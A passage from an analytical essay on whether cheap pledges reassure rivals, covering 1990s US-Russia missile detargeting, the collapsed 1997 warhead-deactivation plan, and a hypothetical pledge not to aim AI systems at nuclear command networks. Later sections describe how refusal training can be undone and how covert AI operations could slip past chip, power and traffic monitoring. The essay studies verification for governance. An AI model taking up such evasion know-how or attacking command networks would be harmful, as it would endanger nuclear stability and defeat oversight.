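Cheap talk can also be informative when a speaker has to choose which issue to stress. In a model by Robert Trager that Yoder describes, two states bargain over two issues. A state that says it cares more about one is believable because it gives up some chance of getting its way on the other. In the 1960s the United States admitted it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to defend Berlin more convincing. But this works best when both sides know they are rivals and want to trade. A hostile state trying to look harmless has an incentive to hide what it cares about.

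*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* adds a case in which businesses bear the cost instead of the leader making the pledge. The leader announces an intention to cooperate, and businesses make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. A leader who planned to back out would presumably hesitate to prompt those changes. Detargeting prompted none, since no company needed to know where the missiles pointed.

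### What defenders of cheap pledges can reply

One can accept the arithmetic and still defend these pledges, because governments do more with a pledge than judge whether it is sincere.

One of those things is to keep negotiating. Patell and Guest call private assurances a textbook case of cheap talk, but they also think diplomacy provides the contacts through which governments can work out more demanding commitments. Regular talks also help when leaders change, because one president's promise is weak evidence of what the next will do. The history gives this argument modest support. The 1994 pledge came out of a joint working group, and three years later Clinton and Yeltsin listed detargeting among their achievements just before announcing a more serious plan. But they also listed the START I treaty and the removal of nuclear weapons from three former Soviet republics, which were much better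 reasons for confidence.

A pledge might also expose a leader to blame for breaking it, though the evidence is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to a rival than for failing to carry out a threat, and others in which it did not punish them at all. This is plausible, because voters who distrust a rival may be pleased when their leader stops accommodating it. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment which concluded that fear of such punishment can make assurances credible. Allies might also object if they begin to doubt promises made to them. Leaders would face any of this blame only if someone found out that they had broken the pledge.

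The last reply is that pledges set expectations. Once a country has said publicly that it doesn't aim missiles at others, people notice when it talks about doing so. Europeans' shock in 2007 at Putin's hints about targeting sites in Poland suggests that such expectations had formed, though Kristensen thought those expectations were naive.

This reply shows how a pledge can become cover for inaction. People's trust is reasonable if they expect safety because of evidence. With the invented numbers above, a pledge justifies raising the estimate from 50% to 51%. A president who speaks as if the pledge had raised it to 80% is claiming the benefit of a step that requires sacrifice and that nobody has taken. Clinton's campaign speeches came close to doing this.

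### The 1997 plan to remove warheads

In March 1997, the same month Blair told Congress that detargeting was cosmetic, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki on a step that would have been much harder to fake (*Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces*, Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

The two countries had signed the START II treaty in 1993, but Russia's parliament had not approved it. In Helsinki the presidents agreed to push back the deadline for destroying the missiles it covered from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. They also agreed to deactivate the missiles by the end of 2003, "by removing their nuclear warheads or taking other jointly agreed steps," so that they would not stay ready to fire for almost five extra years. The missiles were the American MX and the Russian SS-18 and SS-24, according to the Arms Control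 Association's *U.S., Russia Sign START II Accords; Yeltsin Pushes for Treaty*.

Clinton explained why the United States preferred to remove warheads in a report to Congress, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Clinton Report on US-Russia Helsinki Joint Statement* (1998). Removal would disable both countries' missiles to the same degree, and the inspectors who already checked warheads under START I could monitor it. As Blair and colleagues had noted, it would also be slow to reverse and easy to observe.

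A hostile state would therefore have had a reason to avoid this plan. To launch a surprise attack with these missiles, it would first have had to put the warheads back while the other side was watching. It could still have attacked with other missiles, so accepting the plan would not have proved that its intentions were peaceful, but it would have been far better evidence than detargeting.

The plan had weak points from the start. Its wording allowed "other jointly agreed steps" in place of removing warheads, and Russia said it would propose some. The two foreign ministers, Madeleine Albright and Yevgeny Primakov, set out the plan in letters they exchanged in New York that September. In *PRIMAKOV LETTER ON EARLY DEACTIVATION*, Primakov (1997) wrote that the agreement would take effect only when START II did, and that Russia expected a further treaty, START III, to be in force well before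 the deactivation deadline. Russia had not yet ratified START II, and the United States refused to start negotiating START III until it did, so the plan depended on two treaties that were not in force.

Russia ratified START II in the spring of 2000, but on condition that the United States approve the new deadline and several agreements on missile defense. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, Congress never voted on the whole package. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by its START II commitments, and the deactivation letters never took effect. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) reproduces a statement in which Russia's foreign ministry blamed both the American withdrawal and the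 failure to approve the package.

Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the Russian announcement more symbolic than substantive, since START II had never entered into force and was unlikely to. In May 2002 Presidents George W. Bush and Putin had signed a new treaty with lower limits on deployed warheads but without START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads, the type the 1997 plan would have disabled.

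Detargeting was at least carried out, unlike the plan to deactivate warheads, but it required little of either country. The deactivation plan needed money, an agreed method, approval from both parliaments and progress on other treaties, and it collapsed along with those treaties.

The dispute over missile defense explains most of the 1997 plan's failure, so the failure doesn't show that either country was hostile. Russia also had an honest reason for caution, because the plan would have disabled some of its most powerful missiles while the United States kept a larger force safely at sea. In discussing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) argues that accepting inspections is itself an act of trust, because a country that lets inspectors in accepts that it is vulnerable. If so, governments may need some trust before they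 can take steps that would build more. That is probably the best argument for starting with pledges that are easy to make, although the 1994 pledge did not produce enough trust to save the 1997 plan.

### A promise about nuclear command networks

In a hypothetical AI pledge, the country with the strongest AI promises not to direct its AI systems against a rival's nuclear command networks, which carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to crews. This pledge would differ from the Lima and Shenzhen understandings, which are about keeping humans in charge of a country's own decisions.

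A rival would have good reason to want this promise. If its leaders thought AI might soon break into those networks and stop them from retaliating, they might fire earlier in a crisis, or even start a war to prevent the leading state from getting that far ahead. Patell and Guest take this danger seriously, though they stress that nobody knows whether AI could give one country such a decisive advantage.

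A general-purpose AI model can be given a new task about as easily as a missile can be given a new target. Developers train the model once, at great expense, and store the result as a very large file of numbers called weights. Users then tell the model what to do in ordinary language and give it the software tools and network access it needs. The same model can look for flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can fix them, then look for flaws in a rival's launch network so that an attacker can use them. Switching between these tasks doesn't change the weights and takes only the few seconds needed to type a new instruction.

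Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that civilian models are easy to turn to military use, which makes it hard for one country to tell why another is building them. A rival could know exactly which models the leading state owned and still not know what they were being used for.

The comparison with missiles isn't perfect, because militaries try to keep their most sensitive networks off the internet. An attacker might need months to find a way in, perhaps by bribing an insider or tampering with equipment before delivery. That work is more like preparing a missile's target data than selecting a target. But a promise not to direct AI against a rival's networks could still allow this preparation, as the detargeting pledges did. A state that had mapped a network and planted a way in could say that it had not yet directed any AI against it, even though it could begin an attack with one instruction.

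Patell and Guest consider whether developers could train the models to refuse. They also consider a milder version, in which companies write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the public documents that describe how their models should behave. Such a document would be some evidence of good intentions, but a guarantee is much harder to give. Developers still cannot make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can easily undo the training. The rival would also have to believe that the leading state had no secret model without the restriction. The leading state would probably want to keep at least one model with the relevant skills, to look for holes in its own nuclear command network.

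### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can't see what someone has asked a model to do, so most researchers on AI verification look for something physical to check. Nuclear inspectors work from measurements that experts on both sides can confirm, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* argues that nothing equivalent exists for predicting the harm an AI system might do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* reviews the debate and finds some skeptics, but also a case for optimism if governments focus on computing hardware. Large AI systems need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could count more easily than they could check a model's instructions.

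The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared AI work is what it says it is, and they have to rule out large-scale work that it hasn't declared. The report proposes six ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do
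- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors near the chips that measure things like power use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying.

The last three could start fairly soon. The technical ones need more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until that research is done. Power readings look particularly weak by themselves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case, these readings could not rule out hidden computing larger than a machine's entire declared capacity.

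*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* proposes that both sides monitor the entrances of data centers and install cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. It cites the START treaty's monitoring arrangements as a precedent and suggests these measures could be ready in less than two years.

For a promise about cyberattacks, the most relevant idea may be to record the data entering and leaving a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* describes a system that would take a timestamped digital fingerprint of all this traffic. An inspector could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. An AI system that attacks a foreign network from a data center has to send data out, which would leave a trace in the record. But the paper leaves open which uses to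 allow, and an inspector would still have to recognize an attack among an enormous amount of ordinary traffic.

CSET counts long-term verification and chip accounting as installment costs because a state has to keep paying for them. These measures would also tie the state's hands if they made cheating easier to detect. For both reasons, they look like better signals than a bare promise.

### Objections to the checks

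A government might reasonably find these checks too intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty with a much broader aim, shows how intrusive they could be. It provides for inspectors inside data centers and requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. AI companies keep valuable secrets in those buildings, including model weights and customers' data. CSET warns that, in general, being transparent enough to send a signal can conflict with protecting privacy and security.

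Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could let countries prove what they are doing without exposing secrets. But these tools are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an assessment that detailed checks on chip activity are not yet possible without looking at customers' code or data.

To check that no AI system had attacked a rival's nuclear command networks, an inspector would also need to know which networks those were. The rival would have to hand over a list of its most sensitive systems, possibly to the country it feared most. A neutral inspector might help, but few generals would be comfortable giving the list to one either.

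The checks could also miss the use that matters, because Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model. Breaking into a network might take only a few copies of a finished model on a small number of machines. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such small operations could hide within the margin of error of power sensors, and they doubt that whistleblower programs or interviews would reliably uncover them, because so few people need to know. Chip features and data taps might do better, but only on machines that have them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* suggests that similar devices could one day go into military systems such as drones, but leaves open whether anyone can turn arms control commitments into rules that a machine can check.

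A rival may therefore learn little even from a very expensive inspection program. Suppose the leading state opens all its large data centers to inspectors. A hostile state could accept the same inspections and run its attack from a few machines in an office building. If benign and hostile states would accept the inspections equally often, the rival's estimate should stay at 50%, however much the inspections cost. They would be useful for other agreements, such as a limit on training very large models, but poor evidence about this promise.

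Patell and Guest suggest a different way to give the leading state something to lose, which they admit is speculative. The state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A hostile state would have more to lose from this than a benign one, which is what a good signal requires. But the host would have to be sure who was behind an attack, and cyberattacks are hard to trace. The leading state might also decide that a successful attack was worth more than the chips.

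An attack on the rival's command network would have to reach its own computers, which it can search for intruders without asking anyone's permission. It had no such check on detargeting. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that no one had broken in, since a skilled intruder hides, but finding traces of an intruder would be strong evidence of a break-in. The rival probably couldn't tell whether a person or an AI model was responsible, so a promise to keep out of these networks by any means would be easier to judge than one that covers only AI.

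Even then, the intruder would have an excuse, because some military networks carry both nuclear and conventional orders. A government caught in one could say it was only interested in the conventional orders. Yoder gives this ambiguity as another reason reassurance is difficult, since a state with hostile aims can usually claim it was after something less important.
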